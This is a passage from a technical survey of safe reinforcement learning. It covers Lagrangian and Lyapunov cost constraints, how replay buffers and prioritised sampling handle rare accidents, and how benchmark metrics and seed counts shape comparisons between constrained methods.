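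Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained PPO, an on-policy method, on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10. For each task and cost limit, they compared the best of these multipliers with the ordinary gradient rule and a PID rule. The study took 2,480 training runs, with ten seeds per setting. The table covers three of the tasks, and each cell gives average return, then average cost.

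| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed λ | Gradient rule | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Point robot, circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Point robot, buttons | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 |
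| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 |

No rule was best in every case, and the best rule for a task often changed with the limit. Across all 16 combinations of task and limit, the gradient rule exceeded the limit four times, while the PID rule and the fixed multiplier each exceeded it seven times. The PID rule was run with only one setting, which omitted the derivative term, so this isn't a full test of Stooke and colleagues' method.

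The fixed multiplier's result is more surprising. Spoor and colleagues chose it after seeing the results of the whole sweep, but it still missed the limit because runs with the same multiplier ended at very different costs. A designer who needs a limit of 25 might therefore have to train with a stricter one. The study also shows that a method can do well at one limit and poorly at another, so a test at a single limit is weak evidence of how well it works in general. The numbers may not apply to replay methods, because Spoor and colleagues found a different trade-off between return and cost in a small trial with SAC.

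### A cost budget for every state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, and it corrects a violation only after it happens. Chow, Nachum and colleagues, in *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*, instead divide the limit on the whole drive into a condition for each state. They give every state x a cost budget L(x) using a Lyapunov function, a tool for proving that a system stays stable. The budget at the start of the drive is at most d, and in every state the immediate cost plus γ times the expected budget of the next state is at most L(x). If a policy meets this second condition in every state, its total expected cost can't exceed d.

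To build the budget, the algorithm subtracts the current policy's expected cost from the limit and spreads the difference evenly over time. With a limit of 2, an expected cost of 1.5 and γ = 0.99, each step gets (1 − 0.99) × 0.5 = 0.005. In any state, the new action may therefore raise the predicted cost by at most 0.005 over the current policy's action.

Chow and colleagues enforce this in two ways. The first projects the network's parameters onto the set that meets the conditions. Averaging the conditions over states from recorded drives gives CPO's cost constraint, so CPO without its line search is a special case of this method. The second adds a final safety layer that corrects each action. Suppose the current policy drives at 25 m/s, the updated network proposes 27 m/s, and each extra metre per second adds 0.01 to the predicted cost. The layer cuts the proposed speed to 25.5 m/s, which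 adds exactly the 0.005 allowed.

Both versions work with on-policy PPO and with DDPG, which learns from a replay buffer. Chow and colleagues found that their methods balanced performance and safety better than CPO or a Lagrange multiplier in simulated control tasks and on a real robot avoiding obstacles.

The guarantee requires a safe starting policy and accurate critics. Comparing two actions in the same state helps with accuracy, because an error that affects both equally cancels out. Errors in the unused allowance don't cancel this way. If the limit is 2, the policy's true cost is 1.9 and the critic estimates 1.5, the algorithm uses an allowance of 0.5 when only 0.1 is left, and every state gets five times the extra allowance it should have.

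## Which experiences are stored and replayed

A cost critic learns about accidents only from the transitions in its training batches. The designer controls how often costly transitions appear in those batches by setting the buffer size and the rules for dropping old data and drawing batches. Li and colleagues suggested replaying costly transitions more often when costs are rare.

### Size and turnover

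According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and Du, 2026), nearly every off-policy method copies the replay settings of DQN, a 2015 method that learned to play Atari games. The buffer keeps the last million transitions, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive, and every transition is equally likely to be sampled for a batch. A larger buffer keeps old situations available for longer, but the data in its batches is older on average.

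Suppose the car's buffer holds 100,000 transitions, and the car has an accident in one step out of 100. The buffer then contains about 1,000 accidents, and a batch of 256 contains 2.6 on average. The policy then improves, and the accident rate falls to one step in 10,000. After 50,000 more steps, the buffer still holds about 500 old accidents and only 5 new ones, so its accident rate is about 50 times the car's current rate. After another 50,000 steps, the buffer holds no old accidents and about 10 new ones. A batch then contains 0.026 accidents on average, or about one in every 39 batches.

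These batches match the current policy's behaviour, so their average cost is correct. The critic's predictions can still become wrong for situations that the car now avoids. The critic must keep predicting a high cost for following a truck too closely, but few stored transitions now support that prediction. Each update on ordinary driving changes the same network weights and can lower the predicted cost. If it falls far enough, the policy may follow trucks too closely again, and the car has to crash again to relearn the cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* cites a 2016 finding that agents periodically return to states they have forgotten.

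Reservoir sampling, a different rule for dropping data, can slow this loss by keeping a random sample of the whole training history. Suppose the car drives two million steps, with the higher accident rate for the first 200,000 and the lower rate afterwards. A reservoir of 100,000 steps would hold about 109 accidents, compared with 10 in the standard buffer. But the accident rate in the reservoir's data would be about 11 times the current policy's.

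Panahi and colleagues found another problem with such samples. A critic's target relies on its prediction for the next state, which training never corrects directly if no stored transition starts there. In a test on 1,000 transitions from a pinball simulation, a critic trained on only every tenth transition diverged, while one trained on a chain of ten-step transitions, each starting where the last one ended, learned the correct values. Their full method combines such a chain with a small buffer of recent data. It matched the performance of a standard buffer in pinball and 12 Atari games with 10 to 50 times less storage.

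Those tasks had no cost limit, but the result suggests that a designer should store the whole approach to a collision, not just a few separate steps from it. Learning from the approach requires predictions for the next state, unlike learning from a collision that ends the drive.

### Prioritised replay

*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) changed how batches are drawn. It favours transitions with a large temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between the critic's prediction and its training target. New transitions enter with the highest priority, so the critic trains on each at least once. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formulas for the probability of drawing transition i and for its correction weight:

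P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α

w_i = (1/(N P(i)))^β / max_j w_j

Here p_i is the absolute TD error plus a small constant, and N is the number of transitions in the buffer. With α = 0, every transition is equally likely. The correction weight reduces the influence of transitions that the algorithm draws too often. β rises during training, and the correction is complete when it reaches 1.

Suppose the 10 remaining accidents each have a priority of 10, and every other transition has a priority of 0.1. With α = 1, a batch contains 2.5 accidents on average, almost as many as before the car improved. With β = 1, each accident gets a weight of 0.01. The critic trains on accidents a hundred times as often as under uniform sampling, but each counts for a hundredth as much, so the average update is the same. Prioritisation helps because the critic gets many small corrections instead of one large correction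 every 39 batches.

Prioritised replay gives only limited protection against forgetting. Once the critic predicts an accident correctly, the TD error and priority of that transition fall, and the algorithm rarely replays it. As *Actor Prioritized Experience Replay* (2022) points out, the algorithm updates a transition's TD error only when it replays that transition. If the critic's prediction later becomes inaccurate, the stored priority stays low until the algorithm happens to sample the accident again. If the buffer discards its oldest data first, it also removes old accidents regardless of their priority.

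Prioritised replay in a constrained method also requires choosing which critic's error sets the priority. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a weighted mix of the reward and cost errors and adjusts the mix during training. It uses prioritised replay because risk costs are usually close to zero, with occasional spikes. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) stores separate importance weights for the objective and the constraint.

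### A quota for unsafe experience

Storing dangerous experience in a separate buffer lets a designer guarantee that every batch contains some. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) does this for a simulated four-legged robot. Its safety critic predicts whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of steps. The safe buffer holds states that were not followed by a fall within that many steps, and the unsafe buffer holds states that led to a fall. Each batch takes 20% of its data from the safe buffer and 80% from the unsafe one, even when the robot rarely falls. The loss multiplies a state's weight by 0.95 for each step between that state and the fall.

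Five such critics, combined cautiously, control a shield that adjusts the robot's actions when the predicted safety is too low. The policy learns with PPO. With this shield, the robot completed more episodes under random pushes and noisy actions, on flat and uneven ground, than with PPO alone or PPO with a one-step lookahead shield.

Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with a fall predictor based on SafeFall, an earlier method for humanoid robots. The table shows the results when the robot was pushed.

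| Measure | Ground | Ju and colleagues' critic | SafeFall predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted as safe | Flat | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| | Uneven | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe episodes predicted as unsafe | Flat | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| | Uneven | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before a fall | Flat | 30 | 12 |
| | Uneven | 25 | 17 |

The new critic missed fewer falls and gave earlier warnings, but it raised more false alarms. The 80% quota and the cautious way of combining the five critics would both tend to cause false alarms. The two predictors also used different labels, so the comparison can't show how much the separate buffers contributed.

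Quotas can also change during training. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) keeps one buffer for the learner's own experience and another for moments when a teacher took control, mostly in dangerous states. The teacher's share of each batch falls as the teacher intervenes less. This keeps risky situations from dominating the batches, but a learner that has become safe trains on dangerous experience less and less often. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) use a similar declining ratio in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Generative Replay for Autonomous Driving* to mix real driving data with experience from a generative model, and report faster learning and better generalisation than earlier methods.

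### How oversampling distorts the cost

Whether a policy meets an expected-cost limit depends on how often accidents happen, and oversampling accidents makes them more common in the batch than in actual driving. Suppose the only cost is 10 per accident, and a drive lasts 1,000 steps. With one accident in 10,000 steps, the true expected cost is 1 per drive, which is under a limit of 2. The table shows the cost an algorithm would estimate from its batches if it used the priorities from the earlier example without correction weights.

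| Sampling rule | Accidents per batch of 256 | Estimated cost per drive | Correct weight of an accident relative to an ordinary step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.026 | 1 | 1 |
| Prioritised, α = 0.5 | 0.26 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Prioritised, α = 1 | 2.5 | 99 | 0.01 |
| 10% quota for accidents | 26 | 1,000 | 0.0009 |
| 80% quota for accidents | 205 | 8,000 | 0.000025 |

If the algorithm used one of the inflated estimates to set the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty on cost would keep rising even though the car was within its limit, and the car would eventually drive too cautiously. Correction weights restore the true average, but with an 80% quota they remove almost all of each accident's influence.

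Oversampling can also distort the critic's individual predictions. It doesn't change the correct value of an action that always has the same result, but it can bias the estimate when results vary. For example, if overtaking causes a collision once in 100 attempts and a collision has a cost of 10, the expected cost of overtaking is 0.1. If the algorithm replays each collision 100 times as often as each clean overtake, the critic learns a cost of about 5. Ju and colleagues' safety critic has a similar problem, because they interpret its output as a probability but the published loss doesn't correct for the quota. If 1% of states lead to a fall but 80% of the training examples do, a state with a true risk of 1% would get a predicted risk of about 80%. This overestimate is acceptable in a shield, where it adds a safety margin, but not in an algorithm that has to enforce a limit on expected cost.

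In *Replay For Safety*, Szlak and Shamir (2021) deliberately use the distortion caused by biased replay. They prove that Q-learning, a basic method for learning action values, still converges under biased replay if the replay probabilities settle down. However, it converges to the values of an altered problem in which the outcomes favoured by replay are more common. Their method favours replaying actions with highly variable rewards, and it picks the worst results of those actions.

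In one grid world, some moves earn 100 with probability 0.6 and lose 100 otherwise, an average gain of 20. Ordinary Q-learning took these moves because they led straight to the goal. With biased replay in half of all updates, the agent took a longer route around them. In the extreme case that the proof covers, where one action accounts for almost all the variance, that action's apparent average reward would fall from 20 to −40. In a second grid world, the agent learned to walk further from a cliff. The agent became more cautious in both cases, but the designer controls this caution through the replay settings and cannot directly set an acceptable level of cost.

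Another option is to oversample accidents when training the critic but measure the average cost from other data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints* (2024) updates its multiplier using only recent data from the buffer. Li and colleagues keep a separate buffer for the recent costs that limit COX-Q's exploration.

Such estimates are especially noisy when accidents are rare. At one accident per 10,000 steps, the last ten drives have a 37% chance of containing no accident, which would make the estimated cost zero. They also have an 8% chance of containing three or more, which would put the estimate over the limit of 2.

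*Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains the safety critic on a small buffer of drives from the latest policy, while the policy and reward critic learn from a large buffer. This is almost the opposite of the design by Ju and colleagues. The small buffer keeps the safety critic close to the current policy's behaviour, but old accidents soon disappear from its training data. During pre-training, the method seeks new evidence by choosing actions whose predicted risk is just under the allowed threshold.

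### MICE: a memory that adds cost

Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE), the method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, leaves the sampling rule alone. It stores every state in which the previous round's policy incurred a cost, in a compressed form that roughly preserves the distances between states. When the agent enters a new state, the algorithm finds the 10 nearest stored states and computes an extra, "intrinsic" cost:

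c_I = √(Σ ξ/(l² + ξ))

The sum is over the 10 neighbours, l is the distance to each, and ξ is 0.001. If all 10 are at a distance of 0.03, the extra cost is 2.3. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at 1 it is 0.1. The algorithm then normalises these values, multiplies them by a factor β and adds them to the real cost in the critic's training target. The car would therefore incur a cost for approaching a situation like an earlier accident, even if nothing went wrong this time.

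This extra cost would make the critic too cautious if it stayed fixed. MICE compares the critic's predictions with the costs of actual drives, raising β when the predictions are too low and lowering it when they are too high. It also multiplies β by γ^n at the nth update, so the extra cost eventually fades. Until then, the extra cost effectively tightens the limit. If the discounted extra costs add up to 5 and the limit is 25, the update targets a real cost of at most 20.

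The researchers trained MICE for 10 million steps on four navigation tasks and four robots with speed limits, using six seeds. They compared it with two methods designed for zero violations, a PID Lagrangian method and CUP. MICE greatly reduced violations while earning similar or higher returns, and it never broke the limit on the speed-limited robots. Its cost predictions were much closer to the costs measured over 1,000 episodes.

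One ablation replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 to test whether any extra cost would have the same effect. All three constants lowered the return, and 5 caused more violations than 3. The benefit therefore depends on where the algorithm adds the cost. Using more neighbours made the policy safer but slowed the computation.

The paper's claim that the memory also helps against forgetting is harder to accept, because the memory holds unsafe states from the previous round only. If a round has 20,000 steps and the accident rate is one in 10,000, the memory would hold about two such states. It would lose its examples of old dangers as the policy became safe, and the fading β would weaken the effect of any that remained. No experiment tests the agent on a danger it has long avoided.

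MICE also has to visit unsafe states before it can store them. For driving, Li and colleagues suggest building the memory from existing datasets, with resampling to correct for differences between those data and the current policy. They designed MICE for on-policy learning but think the idea could be used in off-policy methods.

### Few tests isolate the sampling rule

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 change only how a constrained method samples its batches. Ju and colleagues varied the critic's horizon and found that 25 steps, or half a second, worked better than 50, but they kept the 80% quota fixed. The MICE ablations varied the extra cost and the number of neighbours. Kim and Oh varied the size of their buffer and found little effect, but didn't test a different sampling rule.

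*Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a paper from outside safe reinforcement learning, uses two ablations to separate the effect of the sampling rule from that of the buffer's contents more cleanly. Its method restarts an agent from promising points in its earlier attempts. One ablation keeps the buffer but chooses the points uniformly instead of by their score. The other keeps the scores but stops updating the buffer after early training.

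A similar test under a cost limit would train one method on identical buffers using uniform, prioritised and quota sampling, each with and without correction weights. It would also need a test for forgetting, which the RECPO experiment lacked, that puts the trained car back in dangerous situations it had stopped encountering.

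## Measuring safety, return and speed in control tasks

Researchers compare most constrained methods on simulated robots, and which method looks safest can depend on the measure they use. A method that uses replay may have more accidents per episode than CPO but fewer in total, because it needs fewer episodes to learn the task.

### The standard tests

Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019, has three robots. Point turns and moves on a flat surface, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. In the Goal task the robot moves to a series of targets, in Button it presses the highlighted button, and in Push it moves a box to a target. The layout changes at random before each episode, so the robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

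The cost is 1 for every step in which the robot does something unsafe, whatever the unsafe behaviour, and 0 otherwise. Unsafe behaviour includes entering a hazard zone, touching a fragile vase or a pillar, pressing the wrong button and hitting a moving object. Each pairing of robot and task has one level with some obstacles and one with many, which makes 18 tasks with a cost.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt these tests on newer physics software and added more robots and tasks. In the velocity tasks, walking robots such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid earn reward for running forward and incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit. Researchers usually set the cost limit at 25 per 1,000-step episode, so the robot is allowed to be unsafe 2.5% of the time.

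Velocity tasks have little randomness, but a learner that ignores the cost breaks the speed limit almost constantly. In OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, SAC without a cost limit exceeded HalfCheetah's speed limit in 982 of 1,000 steps. In navigation tasks, the cost depends on where the obstacles happen to be, and Ji and colleagues found that results varied much more than in velocity tasks.

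A low cost can also mean that the robot has not learned to move. OmniSafe's off-policy methods did not break the humanoid's speed limit in the first million steps, probably because the humanoid could not yet run. OmniSafe therefore reports results for that task after 3 million steps.

### What to measure

Ray and colleagues recommended reporting the final return, the final cost and the cost rate. The table adds four other measures in common use.

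| Measure | Definition | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Final return | Average return per episode at the end of training | Comparing finished policies that meet the cost limit |
| Final cost | Average cost per episode at the end of training, compared with the limit | Policies that train in simulation and then go into use |
| Cost rate | All cost during training divided by all training steps | Training runs of similar length |
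| Total cost | All cost during training | Training in which each unsafe step does real harm |
| Excess cost | Sum over training episodes of the policy's expected cost above the limit, counting zero when it is below | Checking whether the learner kept to its limit |
| Steps to lasting safety | Steps before the cost falls below the limit and stays there | Deciding when close supervision can end |
| Area under the return curve | Return added up over the training steps, often divided by their number | Robots that do useful work while they learn |

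"Total violations" can mean the total cost, the cost above the limit or the number of episodes over the limit. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, because the same total cost usually means the same risk, whether or not an episode stayed within the limit.

The number of steps to lasting safety is sensitive to noise. If a policy's true cost is 20, the limit is 25 and each estimate has a standard deviation of 5, about one estimate in six will exceed the limit. If every later estimate must stay within the limit, the policy will probably never count as safe. Averaging over several evaluations makes this less likely. The area under the return curve favours an unsafe learner that earns reward early, so it should be reported with a measure of cost.

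Ray and colleagues also propose ranking any policy over the cost limit below any policy within it. If two policies are within the limit and trained for the same number of steps, one is better if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. This rule puts safety first, but with a limit of 25, it ranks a policy with an estimated cost of 25.5 below one with 24.5 even when the difference is only noise.

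### Total harm and the rate of harm

Suppose an on-policy learner needs 10,000 episodes at an average cost of 30 per episode, while a learner with replay needs 1,000 episodes at an average cost of 50. The on-policy learner's total cost is 300,000, compared with 50,000 for the learner with replay. However, if each episode has 1,000 steps, the on-policy learner looks safer by cost rate, at 0.03 per step compared with 0.05.

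If the limit is 25 and each learner's cost is the same in every episode, the excess cost is 50,000 for the on-policy learner and 25,000 for the replay learner, so replay again does better. If the on-policy learner averaged 27 instead of 30, its excess would fall to 20,000, below the replay learner's, although its total cost would still be 270,000.

For a robot that learns among people, total cost over training is the right measure. Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate, the average cost per step, because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that harm done early in a much longer run can have little effect on the average. This is a problem when comparing replay methods with on-policy methods, because the on-policy run is often ten times as long.

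When training takes place in a simulator, the final cost matters most. Suppose the policy trained with replay ends at a cost of 22 per episode and the on-policy one at 12. If both had trained in the real world, the extra cost over 25,000 episodes of use would cancel the 250,000 units that replay saved during training. A fleet of 1,000 robots would complete that many episodes after 25 each.

### Do fewer samples mean fewer violations?

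In *Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-Policy*, Kuznetsov (2024) argues that off-policy methods suit safety work better because they need fewer samples and so incur fewer penalties. The benchmark covers six off-policy algorithms on 30 Safety-Gymnasium environments. Kuznetsov reports that off-policy methods scored better on safety measures than on-policy ones at the same level of performance. Matching performance is important because a learner that stops early and achieves little will also have few violations.

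OmniSafe's results allow a rough test of the argument. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* gives results after 10 million steps, while the off-policy methods trained for 1 million or 3 million. Each cell in the table gives the final return, then the final cost. The cost limit is 25. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an adjustable multiplier.

| Task | SAC-Lagrangian steps | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO, 10 million steps | PPO-Lagrangian, 10 million steps |
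|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 million | 1,897 / 5.7 | 3,099 / 14.1 | 3,262 / 12.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,834 / 0.0 | 2,786 / 4.7 | 2,946 / 3.4 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 963 / 20.2 | 1,714 / 13.4 | 962 / 14.0 |
| Swimmer | 1 million | 11 / 22.7 | 65 / 18.2 | 65 / 28.0 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 2,676 / 30.7 | 2,075 / 21.9 | 2,982 / 13.5 |
| Humanoid | 3 million | 5,940 / 17.6 | 6,465 / 0.2 | 6,624 / 5.9 |
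| Car, goals | 3 million | 10.8 / 22.7 | 25.5 / 43.3 | 13.3 / 21.7 |
| Point, goals | 3 million | 21.5 / 19.2 | 20.5 / 28.8 | 13.0 / 25.8 |

SAC-Lagrangian met the limit on seven of the eight tasks, and the two on-policy methods each met it on six. With 10% to 30% of the data, SAC-Lagrangian earned at least 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's return on six tasks, but it did much worse on the ant and the swimmer. The choice of off-policy method also matters, since TD3 with a multiplier met the limit on only four of these tasks.

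These are final costs, so they don't measure the harm done during training. An on-policy learner exactly at the limit would accumulate a cost of 250,000 over 10,000 training episodes. An off-policy learner would exceed that total only if it averaged more than 250 per episode over 1 million steps, or more than 83 per episode over 3 million.

A learner that kept exactly to the cost limit for 10,000 episodes would have a total cost of 250,000. On the ant, a learner could exceed that total early in training, since SAC without a cost limit ended at a cost of 943 per episode and a learner that behaved like that for the first third of its training would already be over 250,000. This is much less likely on the Point robot's goal task, where SAC without a cost limit ended at only 68 per episode. Over 3,000 episodes that adds up to about 203,000, so a learner that ignored safety could have a lower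 total than the one that kept to the limit.

Kuznetsov's argument therefore holds only when the reduction in steps outweighs the rise in the cost rate. The CVPO and COX-Q experiments suggest that it usually does, but a lower total cost during training doesn't make the final policy safe.

### Comparisons with equal data

*SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) ran on-policy and off-policy methods for the same number of steps. Its own method, also called SGPC, adds to off-policy learners that use a multiplier. When the cost critic predicts that an action's cost will exceed the limit, SGPC looks for a nearby action with a lower predicted cost and trains the policy towards it. The table gives final return and cost, again with a cost limit of 25.

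| Task | Steps for every method | CPO | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with SGPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 million | 2,369 / 35.2 | 1,331 / 22.1 | 2,886 / 7.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 1,802 / 30.4 | 3,322 / 195.3 | 2,658 / 0.0 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 1,105 / 61.1 | 932 / 17.1 | 1,121 / 4.0 |
| Walker2d | 1 million | 1,520 / 44.9 | 921 / 27.1 | 2,831 / 1.5 |
| Humanoid | 3 million | 5,393 / 1.7 | 5,974 / 0.5 | 6,006 / 0.0 |
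| Car, goals | 3 million | 12.1 / 29.6 | 34.8 / 25.9 | 31.8 / 13.0 |
| Point, goals | 3 million | 7.1 / 19.4 | 20.6 / 21.3 | 25.6 / 12.6 |
| Point, buttons | 3 million | 12.0 / 31.1 | 32.6 / 26.9 | 29.4 / 14.4 |

CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four robots trained for a million steps, although OmniSafe's version met the limit on the same four after 10 million steps. In navigation, SAC-Lagrangian's return was more than twice CPO's. On the ant, Hopper and Walker2d, its return and cost were both lower than CPO's. SAC with SGPC had a higher return than CPO on every task and met every cost limit.

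The comparison is not entirely fair even when the methods use equal amounts of data. With batches of 20,000 steps, OmniSafe's setting for long runs, CPO would make 50 updates in a million steps. Batches of about 2,000 would allow 500 updates, but each would use a much noisier estimate of the cost. Liu, Zhang and Cong acknowledge that on-policy methods may need more steps to become stable.

### One algorithm, several results

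The two tables also report different returns for SAC-Lagrangian on the same tasks after the same number of steps. On Walker2d, its return is 2,676 in one table and 921 in the other. On the Car robot's goal task, the returns are 10.8 and 34.8, respectively. These differences are larger than many of the gains that papers report for new methods.

Differences in code are one cause. Ji and colleagues ran three libraries' implementations of CPO on the same tasks. Each cell below gives CPO's return as a share of unconstrained PPO's return, then CPO's cost as a multiple of the limit.

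| Task | SafePO | Safety-starter-agents | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.08 / 1.75 | 0.34 / 3.65 | −0.06 / 3.30 |
| Car, goals | 0.78 / 1.63 | 0.94 / 2.49 | 0.46 / 1.25 |
| Point, buttons | 0.12 / 1.61 | 0.70 / 3.01 | 0.03 / 3.25 |
| Point, goals | 0.78 / 1.10 | 0.81 / 1.99 | 0.28 / 2.05 |

SafePO is the researchers' own library, and Safety-starter-agents is OpenAI's. In 2019, Ray and colleagues reported that CPO did surprisingly badly on the 18 Safety Gym tasks, removing only about 40% of unconstrained PPO's excess cost, while PPO-Lagrangian removed 97%. The code may have caused part of that failure, although CPO exceeded the cost limit on these four tasks in all three libraries.

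Tuning is another cause. OmniSafe uses one set of parameters for all tasks, while Stable-Baselines3, a general library, has separate parameters for each. On the swimmer, SAC without a cost limit scored 46 in OmniSafe and 247 in Stable-Baselines3. SAC-Lagrangian's poor result on that robot may therefore be due more to the settings than to replay.

The cost limit adds further uncertainty. A stricter limit can never raise the best possible return, because it only rules out policies. Yet when Liu, Zhang and Cong trained SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier on the ant, its return was 1,618 with a limit of 25, 2,829 with 15 and 1,263 with 5. Most of that variation must come from training rather than from the limit.

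### Averages that hide unsafe runs

In the equal-data comparison, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost on HalfCheetah over five training runs is 195.3, with a standard deviation of 389.3. Four runs with no cost and one with a cost of about 976 would produce almost exactly these figures. The average return of 3,322, with a standard deviation of 3,430, would fit four runs at about 1,600 and one at about 10,200. Most likely, the robot exceeded the speed limit in one run and kept to it in the other four. The run that exceeded the limit raised the average return so much that the paper's table highlights that average among the best for HalfCheetah.

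Averaging over tasks can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues report that all the constrained algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the velocity tasks. TRPO with a multiplier had an average cost of 0.98 times the limit over the six robots, but its cost on the humanoid was 2.38 times the limit.

They also summarise each library's version of an algorithm by dividing its average return by its average cost. This ratio rewards staying far below the cost limit. A policy with a return of 0.5 and a cost of half the limit scores 1.0, while one with a return of 0.9 and a cost equal to the limit scores 0.9, even though the second solves the constrained problem better.

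OmniSafe's *Case Study* evaluates every training episode instead of only the final policy, and reports the largest violation and how often the cost stayed below the limit. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian earned high rewards but had large swings in cost, while a PID-controlled multiplier reduced the largest violations. However, the plots exclude data points more than three standard deviations from the mean, so they may omit some of the worst episodes.

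### How many runs are enough

The random seed sets the network's starting weights and the random events in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Henderson and colleagues in which changing only the seed produced learning curves that did not overlap. It also cites a 2021 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that comparing average scores from five runs per task could make a change that only added noise look helpful in more than half of comparisons.

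A confidence interval shows this uncertainty. If s is the standard deviation between runs, a 95% interval extends about 2.5s either side of the mean with three runs, 1.2s with five and 0.7s with ten. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) also found that intervals on a new benchmark narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose ten. The sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies the standard error by 1.96 regardless of the number of runs, which makes the interval about 30% too narrow with five runs.

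Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarter of the runs before averaging. It works well for returns but is risky for costs. If eight runs have a cost of 10 and two have a cost of 100, the ordinary mean is 28, which is over a limit of 25. The interquartile mean is 10, because it drops both unsafe runs. When safety is critical, the textbook advises also reporting the worst case and the average of the worst outcomes.

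*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes per seed. It reports the share of episodes without any violation, the largest violation in any episode and the safety rate of the worst seed. It selects one version of each policy using short evaluations during training, then tests that version on new episodes, so a lucky evaluation can't inflate the reported score. However, this procedure hides instability, because a run that became unsafe after its best evaluation still counts as a success.

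Matched tests can also reduce noise. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, pairs each episode of one method with the same episode of another, so that variation between episodes cancels out. It then randomly flips the signs of the paired differences to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large. With five seeds, flipping the signs one whole seed at a time gives only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625. Flipping them one episode at a time gives smaller p-values, but it treats episodes from one trained policy as independent evidence about the training method.

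### Steps, updates and hours

"Faster convergence" can mean fewer environment steps, fewer gradient updates or less time on the clock. Steps matter when data are expensive or dangerous to collect. Updates measure how much computation the learning itself needs, and clock time combines the two:

time = steps × time per step + updates × time per update

Suppose that an on-policy method needs 10 million steps and 500 rounds of updates, at 2 seconds per round, and that a replay method needs 1 million steps, with one 5-millisecond update per step. The table shows the total training time at three speeds of data collection.

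| Source of data | Steps per second | On-policy | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 20 | 139 hours | 15 hours |
| Ordinary simulator | 1,000 | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Simulator 200 times faster | 200,000 | 18 minutes | 83 minutes |

Replay uses a tenth of the data in every row, but it saves time only when data collection is slow. In the fast simulator it takes almost five times as long, because the updates take up nearly all the time. The method could make fewer updates per step, but it would then learn less from each step.

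The time per update also depends on the software and the size of the network. In OmniSafe's *Efficiency*, a speed comparison of code libraries, one round of CPO in Safety-starter-agents took 51 seconds with hidden layers of 64 units and 83 seconds with layers of 1,024. *PowerZooJax* therefore records wall-clock time at every evaluation, so that readers can plot learning curves against time as well as steps.

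The fast simulator in the table is realistic. CRAX runs the physics and the learning on a graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues report training up to 200 times faster than on comparable benchmarks that use ordinary processors. They trained every method for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as in OmniSafe's on-policy runs. A robot acting 20 times a second would need 289 days to collect that much experience. None of the seven constrained methods in the main comparison, which included FOCOPS and PPO with several kinds of penalty, was best on every task.

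At this scale, a simulator removes both of the main reasons for replay, because samples take almost no time to collect and an accident during training harms nobody. An on-policy method can collect a very large batch for each update, which reduces the noise in its cost estimate without adding the bias of old data. Replay still has an advantage when the robot has to learn in the real world or the simulator is slow.

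Fast simulation also makes better evaluation practical. Tomilin and colleagues used it to run ten seeds per experiment and to search for good settings for each method, which reduces the problems of small samples and unequal tuning. They found that learning safe behaviour from camera images is still largely unsolved, even with so much data.

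## Tests in simulated driving

A driving simulator has to generate the behaviour of other drivers. Simulators do this differently and count different events as unsafe, so cars that finish without a collision in two different simulators may have passed very different tests.

### CARLA and MetaDrive

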